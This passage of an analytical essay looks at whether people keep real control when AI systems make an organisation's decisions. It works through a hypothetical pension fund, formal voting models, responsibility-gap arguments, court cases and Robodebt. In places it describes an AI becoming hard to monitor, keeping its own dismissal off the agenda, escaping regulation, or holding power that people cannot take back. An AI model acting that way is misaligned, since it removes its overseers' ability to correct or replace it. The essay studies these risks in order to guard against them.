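A system trained this way will sometimes obey people who are wrong. The example above can be used to estimate the loss roughly. Suppose the board is wrong 5% of the time and the system believes its own actions are good with probability 0.99. Deferring leaves the members worse off by about 0.3 per decision if the system is right about that probability, but better off by about 13 if the true probability is only 0.3. Deferring is therefore worthwhile if the chance of such a hidden fault is above roughly 2%, or about 15% for a board that is wrong 20% of the time.

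The trustees also have to trust that the training worked. A system that accepts correction in tests might not accept it when more is at stake, and the AI Security Institute's finding that advanced models are becoming harder to monitor suggests this will get harder to check. Even if the system does accept correction, the constitution gives Anthropic's official processes the final say when the people Claude works for disagree about safety. That is sensible for a developer worried about misuse, but it means the fund's trustees, as customers, would not have the final say in such a dispute.

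### What it costs to leave

Being able to stop an AI system is of little use to the fund if nobody can promptly take over its work. People lose skills they stop using, and hiring outsiders may not help if the whole profession has stopped learning. The MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) describes a model in which AI agents give each person less reason to learn, and shared knowledge shrinks because it depends on individual learning. In the model, modestly accurate AI can still leave people better off overall, but with very accurate AI the damage to shared knowledge outweighs the benefit, and there can be a tipping point. This result is theoretical, and the trustees could also turn to a rival AI system, but any replacement would cost money to find.

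Suppose the fund's system loses 0.5% of the fund's assets each year through poor choices, or about 5% over ten years. While the old staff are still around and the records are easy to move, dismissing the system would cost 4% of the assets, so the trustees would save 1% by doing it. Some years later, dismissing it would cost 15%, because they would have to recruit a whole staff, rebuild the accounts and cover months of late payments, so they would keep it. The fault is the same and the trustees are just as careful as before, but the higher cost of leaving makes it sensible to tolerate a failure they would have corrected earlier.

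The most that sensible trustees will put up with is easy to calculate:

tolerated loss per year = cost of leaving / years over which they would benefit

Over a ten-year horizon, the trustees have a financial reason to leave only if staying loses the fund more than 0.4% a year when leaving costs 4%, or more than 1.5% a year when it costs 15%. The supplier could work this out too. If leaving costs 15%, it could let quality slip or raise its fees until the fund was losing nearly 1.5% a year, and the trustees would still have no financial reason to leave.

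The right time horizon depends on whose money it is. A change that costs 15% would gain 1.5% for a member who will rely on the fund for three more years and 20% for a member with forty years ahead. Older members could therefore reasonably want to keep a system that younger members want to stop using, and the trustees can't follow both.

All this assumes that the trustees know about the 0.5%, which they probably would not. If luck alone moves the fund's yearly result by about 2% in either direction (one standard deviation), it would take

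(2 × 2 / 0.5)² = 64 years

of results before the average loss was twice its margin of error. Trustees who wait to be sure will always be too late to leave cheaply. They could do better by letting a rival system run a tenth of the fund in a similar way. Both portfolios would share most of the market's ups and downs, and if the gap between them varied by only 0.5% a year, four years would be enough.

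Keeping a way out costs money even when nobody uses it. Suppose a small human staff and a rival system cost 0.1% of assets a year, or 1% over ten years, and keep the cost of leaving at 4%. If the current system loses 0.5% a year, the precaution barely pays for itself, since leaving saves only 1%. If it loses 3% a year, the trustees would leave in either case, and the cheaper exit saves them 11% of the fund. On these figures, the precaution is worthwhile if the chance of the larger loss is above about one in eleven. A board that thinks the chance is lower will cut the precaution, and until something goes wrong, its fund will look better run than those that keep it.

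### How dependence feeds itself

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how competition could widen the gap between 4% and 15% across a whole economy, even if nobody plans badly. Companies that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind those that do. Once AI runs enough of their operations, business moves too fast for people to follow, so companies need more AI to keep up. The systems start with emails and administration, and go on to run departments and supply chains. Eventually people lose the skills to take over again, and switching the systems off would take away their livelihoods. Hendrycks and colleagues think armies face the same pressure, because a force without AI would lose to a force with it.

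Kaczynski's drift argument also ended with people unable to turn the machines off. Hendrycks and colleagues add a reason why people might see this danger and still fail to avoid it. If the fund kept human managers so that it could take decisions back from the AI cheaply, it would have to pay them every year, and members who were free to switch might move their money to a fund without human managers. The trustees would bear this cost alone, but general dependence on AI would fall only if every fund agreed to do the same.

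The argument is a sketch of a process, with no estimate of how fast or how far it goes. Some steps in that process are easy to resist. Regulators already make banks hold capital that earns them less than they would like, and because the rule applies to all banks, none loses business to a less careful rival. A rule requiring every pension fund to be able to run for a month without its main AI system would work similarly, at least within one country. It would be much harder to get rival armies to accept such a rule.

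Hendrycks and colleagues also sometimes write about dependence on AI in general and sometimes about dependence on particular systems. A fund that could never go back to human managers might still be able to change its AI system every three years, and that ability may be what gives the trustees control.

### Counting who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, try to make this kind of loss measurable using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. A coalition is decisive if the group chooses what the coalition's members want whenever they agree, and minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and whether they consist of humans or AI systems.

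They identify three ways people can lose influence over decisions. Humans may leave decision-making roles, AI systems may gain a say, or AI systems may shape which options people see. The table applies these to a version of the fund in which five trustees decide by majority vote.

| Arrangement | Minimal decisive coalitions | Of these, all human |
|---|---|---|
| Five trustees vote | 10, each with 3 members | 10 |
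| Two seats go, leaving three trustees | 3, each with 2 members | 3 |
| Five trustees and two AI systems vote | 35, each with 4 members | 5 |
| Five trustees vote, but only on options that one AI system selects | 10, each with 3 trustees and the system | 0 |
| One AI system decides everything | 1, with 1 member | 0 |

Giving two AI systems a vote raises the number of minimal coalitions from 10 to 35, but only one in seven of them is all human. Humans lose more control when a system chooses the options. The trustees then cast every vote but can't get anything the system leaves off the list, so the system has the same role as Dahl's executive committee.

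In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. The fund's dismissible system makes every investment decision but does not decide whether it stays, so the fund has not reached this state. It would do so if the system could also decide whether it stays, perhaps by keeping the question off the board's agenda. The coalition does not have to consist of AI systems, and a human dictator would also meet the condition.

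In the interview with RAND, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to come back from an end state run by AI. The AI systems would have to choose to return power, people might no longer have the expertise to use it, and removing the systems from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. These obstacles depend on conditions at the time, so they could be absent even if the coalition count were at its worst, or present much earlier. For example, the fund's indispensable system has no vote and a majority of trustees can legally dismiss it, but the cost of leaving still prevents them from doing so.

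A count of formal votes would also not detect trustees who approve whatever they see. Five such trustees would produce the perfect score in the table's top row. Boudreaux's warning signs are more useful here. He would look at how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision one system handles. Override rates are as ambiguous as approval rates, but the other two signs are easier to interpret. For example, a board that used to have a week to decide on each large investment and now has an hour has probably lost some control.

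Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, and keep the expertise and institutional knowledge needed to do it. They also suggest minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. For the fund, the test could be a yearly drill in which staff run a small part of the portfolio and pay real pensions with the system switched off. If the drill went badly, the trustees would learn that they might be unable to take decisions back in practice, even if they have the legal power to do so.

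### Electricity and markets

Irreversible dependence on a system is not enough to end human control. Hendrycks and colleagues compare future AI systems to power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm, but the comparison counts against them. Rich societies have depended on electricity for a century and could not go back, yet nobody says that they have lost control to the grid. They depend just as deeply on markets.

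The reply is right that dependence alone proves little, but electricity is a poor comparison for a system that makes decisions. A grid carries power to hospitals and casinos without choosing between them, and people notice immediately when it fails. The fund's system chooses where the money goes, and its failures could take decades to show up in the results. People can also replace any power station while the others keep running, so they can depend completely on electricity without depending on any one supplier.

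Markets are a better comparison because they settle things that matter to people, such as what a nurse earns or which town gets the factory. Nobody could switch markets off, but governments still steer them by banning products, setting minimum wages and breaking up monopolies. That is encouraging for anyone who expects to live with AI systems that are too disruptive to turn off.

Yet markets also limit what governments can do. A government whose lenders distrust its budget may have to change it, whatever its voters wanted. In his reply to Green, Dahl himself wrote that corporate capitalism was much less favourable to the democratic process than the farm economy it replaced in the United States, partly because it left people with more unequal political resources. He also complained that both sides of the argument over capitalism paid too much attention to who owns things and too little to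 who controls them. The comparison will not reassure someone who thinks markets already have too much power over governments.

People have some influence on a market just by taking part in it, because prices respond to what they buy, sell and refuse to work for, though they may lose much of that influence if nobody needs their work. An AI system running a fund has no such built-in link to what its members want. A capable AI system with the wrong aims could also have its own plan for escaping regulation, which a market does not, though the companies in it may.

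The comparison does support depending on AI in a way that leaves every part replaceable. The fund could give three competing AI systems a third of the money each and move assets away from whichever did worst. The trustees might never be able to manage without AI, but they could dismiss any one system at a cost the fund could bear. The arrangement would fail if all three systems ran on the same company's model, because changing suppliers would not free the trustees from that model's faults.

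## Who answers for decisions no person made

Replacing an AI system may improve later decisions, but it doesn't help the people harmed by earlier ones. Suppose the pension fund's loan to the foreign port fails and the fund has to cut pensions by 5%. The members will want to know who decided to lend the money, why, and what will happen to that person.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a meeting of the fund's members. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Somebody has to attribute the decision to an actor before this process can start.

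If a human manager had made the port loan, her name would be on the file, she could tell an inquiry what she had known about the port, and the trustees could dismiss her. When an AI system makes every decision, it is hard to attribute any of them to a person. The trustees approved the loan but couldn't judge it, and the company that built the system had never heard of the port. The trustees can explain their approval only by saying that the system's proposals had usually worked out. The system can produce a fluent account of its reasons, but that account may not describe what led to the proposal. The trustees can replace the system, which is closer to a repair than a punishment, but no court can fine or imprison it.

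### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) gave this problem its name in *The Responsibility Gap*. He argued as follows.

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. An operator who follows the manual knows what the machine should do, and if it does something else, the manufacturer is at fault.
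3. A machine that learns goes on changing its own behaviour after it leaves the factory, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.
4. Neither of them can therefore fairly bear responsibility for the harm it causes.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

The third step is too strong, because people who can't predict a particular event can still foresee events of that kind. A dog's owner knows that dogs bite, even without knowing whom this one will bite. The fund's supplier could not have foreseen the port loan, but it knew that any system making thousands of loans would make some bad ones. Matthias's argument works best for kinds of harm that nobody had reason to expect, and after the first such harm, people have reason to expect more.

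### The nearest human

When no person made a decision, the bodies that judge responsibility often blame whoever was closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone" (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, a human with little control may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it.

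One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so pilots with little practice at flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude had to take over. They made serious mistakes, but accounts that blamed only pilot error left out how automation had helped make those mistakes likely.

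The trustee who signed the port loan is the obvious crumple zone at the fund. Blaming her for misjudging the port would be unfair, given the evidence that even experts mostly follow a capable system's advice. She also doesn't meet the tracing condition for meaningful human control, because she never understood the system. It would still be fair to criticise her for agreeing to approve loans she knew she couldn't assess.

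### Liability without fault

The law can make someone pay for harm without deciding who was to blame. Under strict liability, a party pays even if it took reasonable care, as manufacturers often do for defective products. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. Neither rule requires that the payer could have predicted the harm, so Matthias's argument doesn't make them unworkable, even if he is right about blame.

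Strict liability can also prevent harm. Suppose the fund's system has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 million loss, and a test costing $400,000 a year would halve that chance. A supplier that had to pay for the whole loss would expect to pay $1 million a year without the test and $500,000 with it, so it would buy the test. But a supplier with only $10 million could not pay more than that, so the test would save it only $50,000 a year on average, and it would not buy it. Strict liability works well only if the supplier is rich enough to pay for the harm or the law requires it to carry insurance.

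It also matters who pays. If a court orders a public pension fund to compensate its members, the money comes from the members' own pensions or from taxpayers, so the order achieves little unless the supplier, an insurer or the trustees personally have to pay. Existing rules may not require them to. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, counts software as a product, but it covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, not purely financial losses such as a failed loan.

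The members may also want more than money. *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) argues that people who suffer harm look for somebody who deserves punishment, and that with autonomous machines there may be no such person. Compensation doesn't meet that demand. It is debatable whether this is a problem, since a society might be better off with less appetite for punishment, but a frustrated public may blame someone who had little control over the decision.

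### Blaming the decision to deploy

Another reply to Matthias is that the blame belongs to an earlier act. A drunk driver can't predict which pedestrian he will hit, but people still blame him for choosing to drive. In the same way, the trustees chose to let a system they couldn't check make every decision, and the supplier chose to sell it for that purpose. The people who made those choices can explain them.

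This is convincing if the trustees were careless. But if they tested the system for years, found that it did better than human managers, and kept the option to stop using it, then deploying it was reasonable. No one is at fault for a bad loan in that case, just as no one is at fault when a patient dies after a surgeon did everything right. Matthias would call this a responsibility gap, but people already treat bad luck this way, and strict liability can still compensate the members.

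The case for holding the people who deployed a system responsible for its decisions is weaker once the system has become indispensable. Ten years after a pension fund adopts a system, for example, the trustees who chose it may have retired. Their successors renew the contract each year because ending it would stop the pensions, so they have never really decided to deploy it. The original trustees did decide, but they could not have known what the system would become.

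### Systems that refuse to break the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter (2025) propose that developers design AI agents to refuse seriously illegal actions, even when their principals order them, so that there are fewer wrongs for anyone to answer for. They call an agent that is loyal to its principal but has no such limit an "AI henchman". They argue that the law could place duties directly on AI agents without granting them rights or treating them as persons. They think law-following matters most in government, where the threat of punishing officials afterwards is often weak and where human employees who refuse unlawful orders have been an important safeguard.

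If an AI system replaced all those employees, its willingness to refuse would be the only such safeguard left inside the organisation. That is a strong reason to want law-following systems wherever AI makes every decision. Such a system would not have prevented the port loan, though, because unwise lending is usually legal. It would also have to interpret the law, and officials who wanted a different answer might try to change its instructions or the facts it receives.

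### A score that counts as a decision

A court may have to establish whether a human decided anything before it can settle who is accountable. The Court of Justice of the European Union faced that problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. According to the judgment, a lender turned down a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, refused to reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

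EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued in effect that it had made no decision when it calculated a person's credit score. But the EU Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low.

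The judges were worried that OQ would be unable to get an explanation of her score. If only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain to her the logic behind the score. The bank would have to but couldn't, because it generally doesn't have that information. Treating the score as the decision gives the duty to SCHUFA, which is able to explain it.

Such a decision is unlawful unless a contract makes it necessary, legislation authorises it with safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Those safeguards include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law gave SCHUFA the authorisation it needed.

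Under the ruling, a trustee's signature isn't enough to make a decision human. Suppose the fund's system scores members who ask for an early pension because of financial hardship, and the trustees refuse nearly everyone with a low score. A court following the SCHUFA ruling could treat the score as the decision, whoever signs the letter. In the terms used earlier, it would attribute the decision to whoever has real authority and give little weight to formal authority.

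The ruling has two relevant limits. First, according to a commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders use the scores. It set no threshold, so it is unclear what would happen if lenders followed a low score only 70% of the time. Second, the right protects individuals against decisions about themselves, and the port loan isn't a decision about any of the million members it may affect.

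### A letter that did not

An Australian court reached almost the opposite result. In November 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$335,000 was interest, and his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An officer spoke to both men and then typed some details into a computer template. The resulting letter, which the officer never read, stated that the office would accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him that it had sent the letter in error and that he still owed most of the interest.

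In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three appeal judges in the Federal Court of Australia agreed that the tax office's letter, read naturally, meant the payment would clear the whole debt. But two of them ruled against Pintarich, holding that a decision to cancel the interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The officer had reached no conclusion, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much, so the letter expressed a decision that nobody had made. The majority accepted that this might seem unfair but thought such a situation was unlikely to arise often.

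Justice Kerr dissented. He observed that government departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk, doubted that cases like this one would stay rare, and said that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". In his view, the court should ask whether the letter arose from the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would regard it as a decision. Otherwise, an agency could disown anything it had sent by showing that its officer had meant something else.

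In October 2018 the High Court, Australia's highest court, refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little prospect of success (The Tax Institute, 2018). The academic article *Deliberation and automation* uses the case to argue for a more flexible, modern interpretation of "decision". Parliaments can also settle the matter by legislation. Kerr mentioned an Australian law on business names under which a computer program's decision counts as the agency's own.

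If a court applied the majority's reasoning to the fund, a member could be in Pintarich's position. Suppose the system tells her in writing that she can retire at 60 on a full pension, and she gives up her job. The trustees could say that none of them had reached any conclusion about her, so there was no decision to hold them to. This defence would be stronger the more completely they had delegated.

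She might still win on other grounds. Pintarich tried to argue on appeal that the letter had created a contract, or that it would be unjust to let the tax office go back on it. The judges refused to rule on either argument because he hadn't raised them at the trial. The majority also stressed that the facts were unusual.

In neither case had a person weighed what mattered. The lack of human judgement gave OQ grounds for extra legal protection but left Pintarich with nothing to rely on. Lawmakers who expect AI systems to make most official decisions will have to choose between these approaches, and the European one is better for the people affected.

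### Directors who delegate

Company law assigns responsibility for decisions in advance. Directors may delegate almost any task, but they must keep supervising whoever does the work.

The English case *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999) followed the collapse of Barings Bank in 1995, after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost £827 million. Leeson also ran the office that recorded and settled his trades, which let him hide the losses. The judge disqualified three former directors from running companies. He held that directors may trust the people below them to a reasonable extent, but must still supervise the functions they delegate and keep up enough knowledge of the business to do so.

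The fund has the same weakness as Barings, because the system that makes the investments also supplies most of the figures the trustees use to judge them. A board that allowed this without independent records could be in breach of its duties even if every investment did well.

A board can't delegate some tasks. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the directors of the Australian property group Centro had approved accounts that listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Managers and outside auditors had also missed the error, but the Federal Court of Australia held that the directors should have read and understood the accounts themselves. So the fund's trustees couldn't defend false accounts by saying that a highly reliable system had prepared them.

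Pension law can be more lenient. Under Britain's Pensions Act 1995, trustees who delegate investment to a qualified fund manager are not responsible for the manager's mistakes if they took reasonable steps to satisfy themselves that the manager was experienced and working competently. An AI system can't be the manager in the legal sense, but the company that runs it could be. Whether the trustees are responsible would then depend on what counts as a reasonable step when none of them can follow the system's reasoning. Planting bad trades to see whether a reviewer catches them, or running a rival system alongside, might be enough, but reading the system's own reports probably would not.

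Mateescu (2026), in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, applies similar ideas to AI agents. He writes that delegation redistributes responsibility rather than removing it. The five conditions he proposes for legitimate delegation are authorisation, a limited scope, oversight that people can understand, the ability to contest results, and the preservation of people's practical skills. On his account, the trustees need to be able to reconstruct what the system did, on whose authority and for what purpose, but they needn't understand how it works internally. This standard is realistic and would at least give an inquiry into the port loan a starting point.

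### Human oversight as a legal duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

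These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, credit and public benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The list of areas covers systems that recruit and dismiss staff, but not those that buy and sell investments for a fund. Article 14 would therefore apply when the fund's system dismissed a clerk, but not when it lent a tenth of the fund to a port. Where the duty applies, it could help with the explanation step, because a trained overseer would know something about why the system acted. It could also create crumple zones, because an overseer with a stop button and two hundred decisions an hour has formal authority over every decision and is therefore easy to blame when one goes wrong.

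### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is one of the best documented cases of automated decisions going wrong on a national scale, though it used no AI in the modern sense. It ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia judgment that approved the final compensation, describes how it worked. The government took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the fortnightly figure with what the person had reported when claiming benefits. If the two differed, the person had to explain why, and anyone who didn't supply enough information owed a debt.

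Averaging income over a year can make truthful reports look false. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and truthfully reports no income while on benefits for the other half. Averaging attributes A$1,000 to her in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 in income.

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, roughly A$4,000 each, and recovered about A$751 million. It took money from benefit payments, tax refunds and bank accounts. Some people went without food and some took their own lives, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The article puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

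The scheme reversed accountability by making citizens answer for the result of a calculation and face the consequences if they couldn't. The forums that might have stopped the scheme did not do so. A tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging as proof of a debt, but each ruling settled only one person's case.

People had designed the method and could predict exactly what it would do, so there was no responsibility gap of Matthias's kind. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a memorandum that said the law would have to change. The proposal prepared for Cabinet the following month said no new legislation was required and didn't mention averaging. A law-following AI system in the department might have refused at that point if it had read the statute as the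 lawyers did.

Investigators spent years working out who was to blame. A royal commission reported in July 2023 and referred several people to other bodies. In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct 97 times. Kathryn Campbell, with 12 breaches, and Renée Leon, with 13, had both headed the department that ran the scheme. Neither could be sanctioned because both had left the service, but they must disclose the findings if asked when seeking government work within five years. The Public Service Commission recommended reprimands, fines and demotions for the four who were still employed, one of whom retired before being sanctioned. In The Nightly's *Kathryn Campbell among 12 public servants found to have breached the code*, Leon replied that she had ordered the scheme to stop when ministers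 delayed, and that the government ended her appointment two weeks later.

The last investigation ended in March 2026. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of the six people it examined engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials during preparation of the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission referred neither of them to prosecutors because their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, a former prime minister. A victim quoted in Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public* called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

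These inquiries produced two conflicting principles. The public service commissioner wrote that leaders remain accountable for work they delegate, and that it isn't enough for an official to say "but I wasn't told". Morrison, in a statement reported in Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’*, welcomed the anti-corruption commission's view that ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice. If an AI system gave the advice, a minister could make the same argument, and there might be no official to blame.

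Without officials who knew what was happening, the victims would also have had no basis for their later claim. They first sued for the return of money unlawfully taken and for negligence, and settled in 2021 for about A$112 million. The royal commission then published thousands of documents about what particular officials had known, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. These documents allowed the victims to allege misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew the conduct was unlawful and harmful, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, of which A$475 million is compensation.

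If an AI system had designed the scheme, a claim for the return of the money could have gone ahead much as before, because it didn't depend on anyone's state of mind. The misfeasance claim would have been much harder. Vicarious liability makes a government answer for its employees' wrongs, but an AI system is not an employee, and courts don't know how to assess its knowledge. The victims would have had to show that some official was reckless in deploying the system. They might have had better records, because a system's instructions and outputs can all be stored, while officials forget things and avoid writing them down.

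### Accountability without control

Accountability and control can exist separately. An absolute monarch whose subjects reliably obey has control but answers to nobody. A supplier that is strictly liable for an AI system it can neither predict nor correct is accountable for decisions it doesn't control. So a law that always made someone liable for AI decisions wouldn't show that people controlled the systems, and a board that fully controls its system could still be free to ignore the organization's members.

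Accountability mainly gives the fund's members some control over the people who make decisions for them. If trustees must explain the port loan at a meeting where members can remove them, they have a reason to choose investments the members would accept. This works only while the trustees can change what the system does. If the fund can't do without the system and the trustees can't judge its proposals, the members can keep replacing the board and still get the same loans.

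Holding someone to account also gives that person a reason to seek control. A supplier that has to pay for every bad loan will want a say in which loans the system may make, and will probably write limits into the contract. If the trustees can't afford to leave, they will have to accept those limits, and strict liability will have moved some of their control to the supplier.

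## Economic leverage when human work is no longer needed

Anyone an institution can't do without usually gets a say in how it runs. A supplier, for example, can dictate terms to a pension fund that can't afford to switch, even though the contract puts the fund in charge. Most people get their say through their work. A government listens to nurses partly because they vote, but also because hospitals close when they strike. If AI systems did the nursing, nurses would still have their votes, but nobody knows how much influence those votes would give them without the strikes. The same doubt applies to the trustees' right to instruct the pension fund's AI system and to the members' right to the assets it manages.

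### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people could lose their influence over society without any AI system trying to take it, which they call gradual disempowerment.

1. The economy, culture and the state serve people partly because people control them openly, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy.
2. They also serve people because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so an institution that treats people badly enough loses help it depends on.
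3. AI systems become cheaper and better than people in almost all these roles, including making decisions, making art and keeping people company.
4. Organisations that replace people outcompete those that don't, so replacement spreads even if nobody wants the overall result.
5. Institutions then have less reason to serve people. Open control weakens too, because people play a smaller part in what institutions do and have less to bargain with.
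6. Losses in one area cause losses in the others. Companies without human workers can still pay for lobbying, a state that lives on taxes from those companies has reason to favour them, and a culture that AI systems mostly produce may persuade people that AI should decide more.
7. Eventually people can't reverse the process.

Kaczynski's drift argument depended on machines making decisions too complex for people to make intelligently. The argument about economic leverage could hold even if people understood every decision, because it is about whether anyone with power would have a reason to listen to them. It is weaker for customers than for workers, because people who live on dividends or state payments still buy things. Companies would go on competing for their money, at least while people had a large share of the money.

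Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of wealth and influence shrinks, though they may live better than anyone does today. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a very rich economy, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an extreme form of relative disempowerment, in which people stay numerous and prosperous and may keep their formal authority, but permanently lose meaningful influence over where civilisation is going. The paper defines the loss as permanent only if people have no realistic way to restore that influence. This condition is hard to meet, because people with a small share of a huge economy might still have enough resources to win back more influence.

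### A richer public that the state needs less

People could become richer and lose leverage at the same time. For example, a country might tax income from work at 30% and income from capital, such as profits and rents, at 20%. Automation might then triple national income, with most of the gain going to capital.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 300 |
| Income from work | 60 | 15 |
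| Income from capital | 40 | 285 |
| Tax revenue | 26 | 61.5 |
| Share of revenue from work | 69% | 7% |

The government could now spend more than twice as much on every citizen without raising tax rates. But suppose half the workers go on strike. Before automation, the government would lose 9 of its 26 in tax on wages, and soon part of the 8 it collects from other taxes, because factories can't run without staff. After automation, it would lose about 2 of its 61.5, so it would no longer need to give the strikers what they want to protect its revenue, though it might still do so for another reason, perhaps because an election is near.

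Economic leverage would move from people who can stop working to people who can invest elsewhere. One could say that the public still pays nearly all the tax, since capital belongs to people too, but a retired teacher with a few shares can't put pressure on a finance minister by threatening to sell them.

### The intelligence curse and the record of oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) predict that powerful actors will lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people once AI does the work. They expect companies to stop hiring at entry level and then lay people off from the bottom up, which they call "pyramid replacement". Capital would then matter more than human ability, and today's owners might keep their position indefinitely because nobody could work their way up to join them.

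The term "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their people worse than countries without them. A government funded by oil doesn't need an educated workforce to tax, so it has less incentive to invest in its people. Drago and Laine think AI would have the same effect on a larger scale, for companies as well as states.

Political scientists disagree about how strong the resource curse is. Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that reliance on oil exports was associated with less democracy. One of his explanations was that oil money lets governments tax lightly and spend generously, so citizens demand less say in government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* that oil states differ from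 other countries in many ways besides oil. They tracked countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and found that growing reliance on resources did not make them more authoritarian. Some of their results suggested the opposite. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that the harm appears only after the 1970s, when governments in producing countries took over income that had mostly gone to foreign companies. If they are right, the danger depends on who receives the income, and a state that took most of the profits from AI would be more like the later oil states than one that left them with private companies.

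Norway is the usual counterexample. It had been a stable democracy for decades when it found its first big oil field in 1969, and it remained one. The state puts its oil income into an investment fund and aims to spend only the expected return, about 3% a year. Norway shows that established institutions can survive a lot of resource wealth. But Norwegians still work, and the fund pays for only about a fifth to a quarter of government spending, so their government still needs them. In the invented example, taxes on work supply only 7% of revenue.

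The monarchies of the Persian Gulf are closer to that figure. Several of them spend lavishly on their citizens, who cannot vote their rulers out. That counts against the prediction that rulers will neglect people they don't need, but not against the fear that such people will have little power. These states were never democracies, so they aren't evidence of whether an existing democracy would decay. They also still depend on soldiers, police and millions of foreign workers. A state with AI systems in all those jobs would need its people less than any oil state has.

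### What full automation does to wages

The example's fall in income from work, from 60 to 15, is steeper than some economists expect. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computing power, or "compute", keeps growing and AI could do every kind of work given enough of it. AI ends up doing at least part of all the work that growth depends on, which Restrepo says includes decision making. People may keep some less essential jobs, perhaps in hospitality or the arts, but their pay can't rise above the cost of having AI do the same job.

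Wages don't fall to zero, because compute is scarce and a worker saves some of it. A person's wage settles at the value of the compute needed to replace them. If AI can do some of every kind of work, then:

labour's share of income = human compute / (machine compute + human compute)

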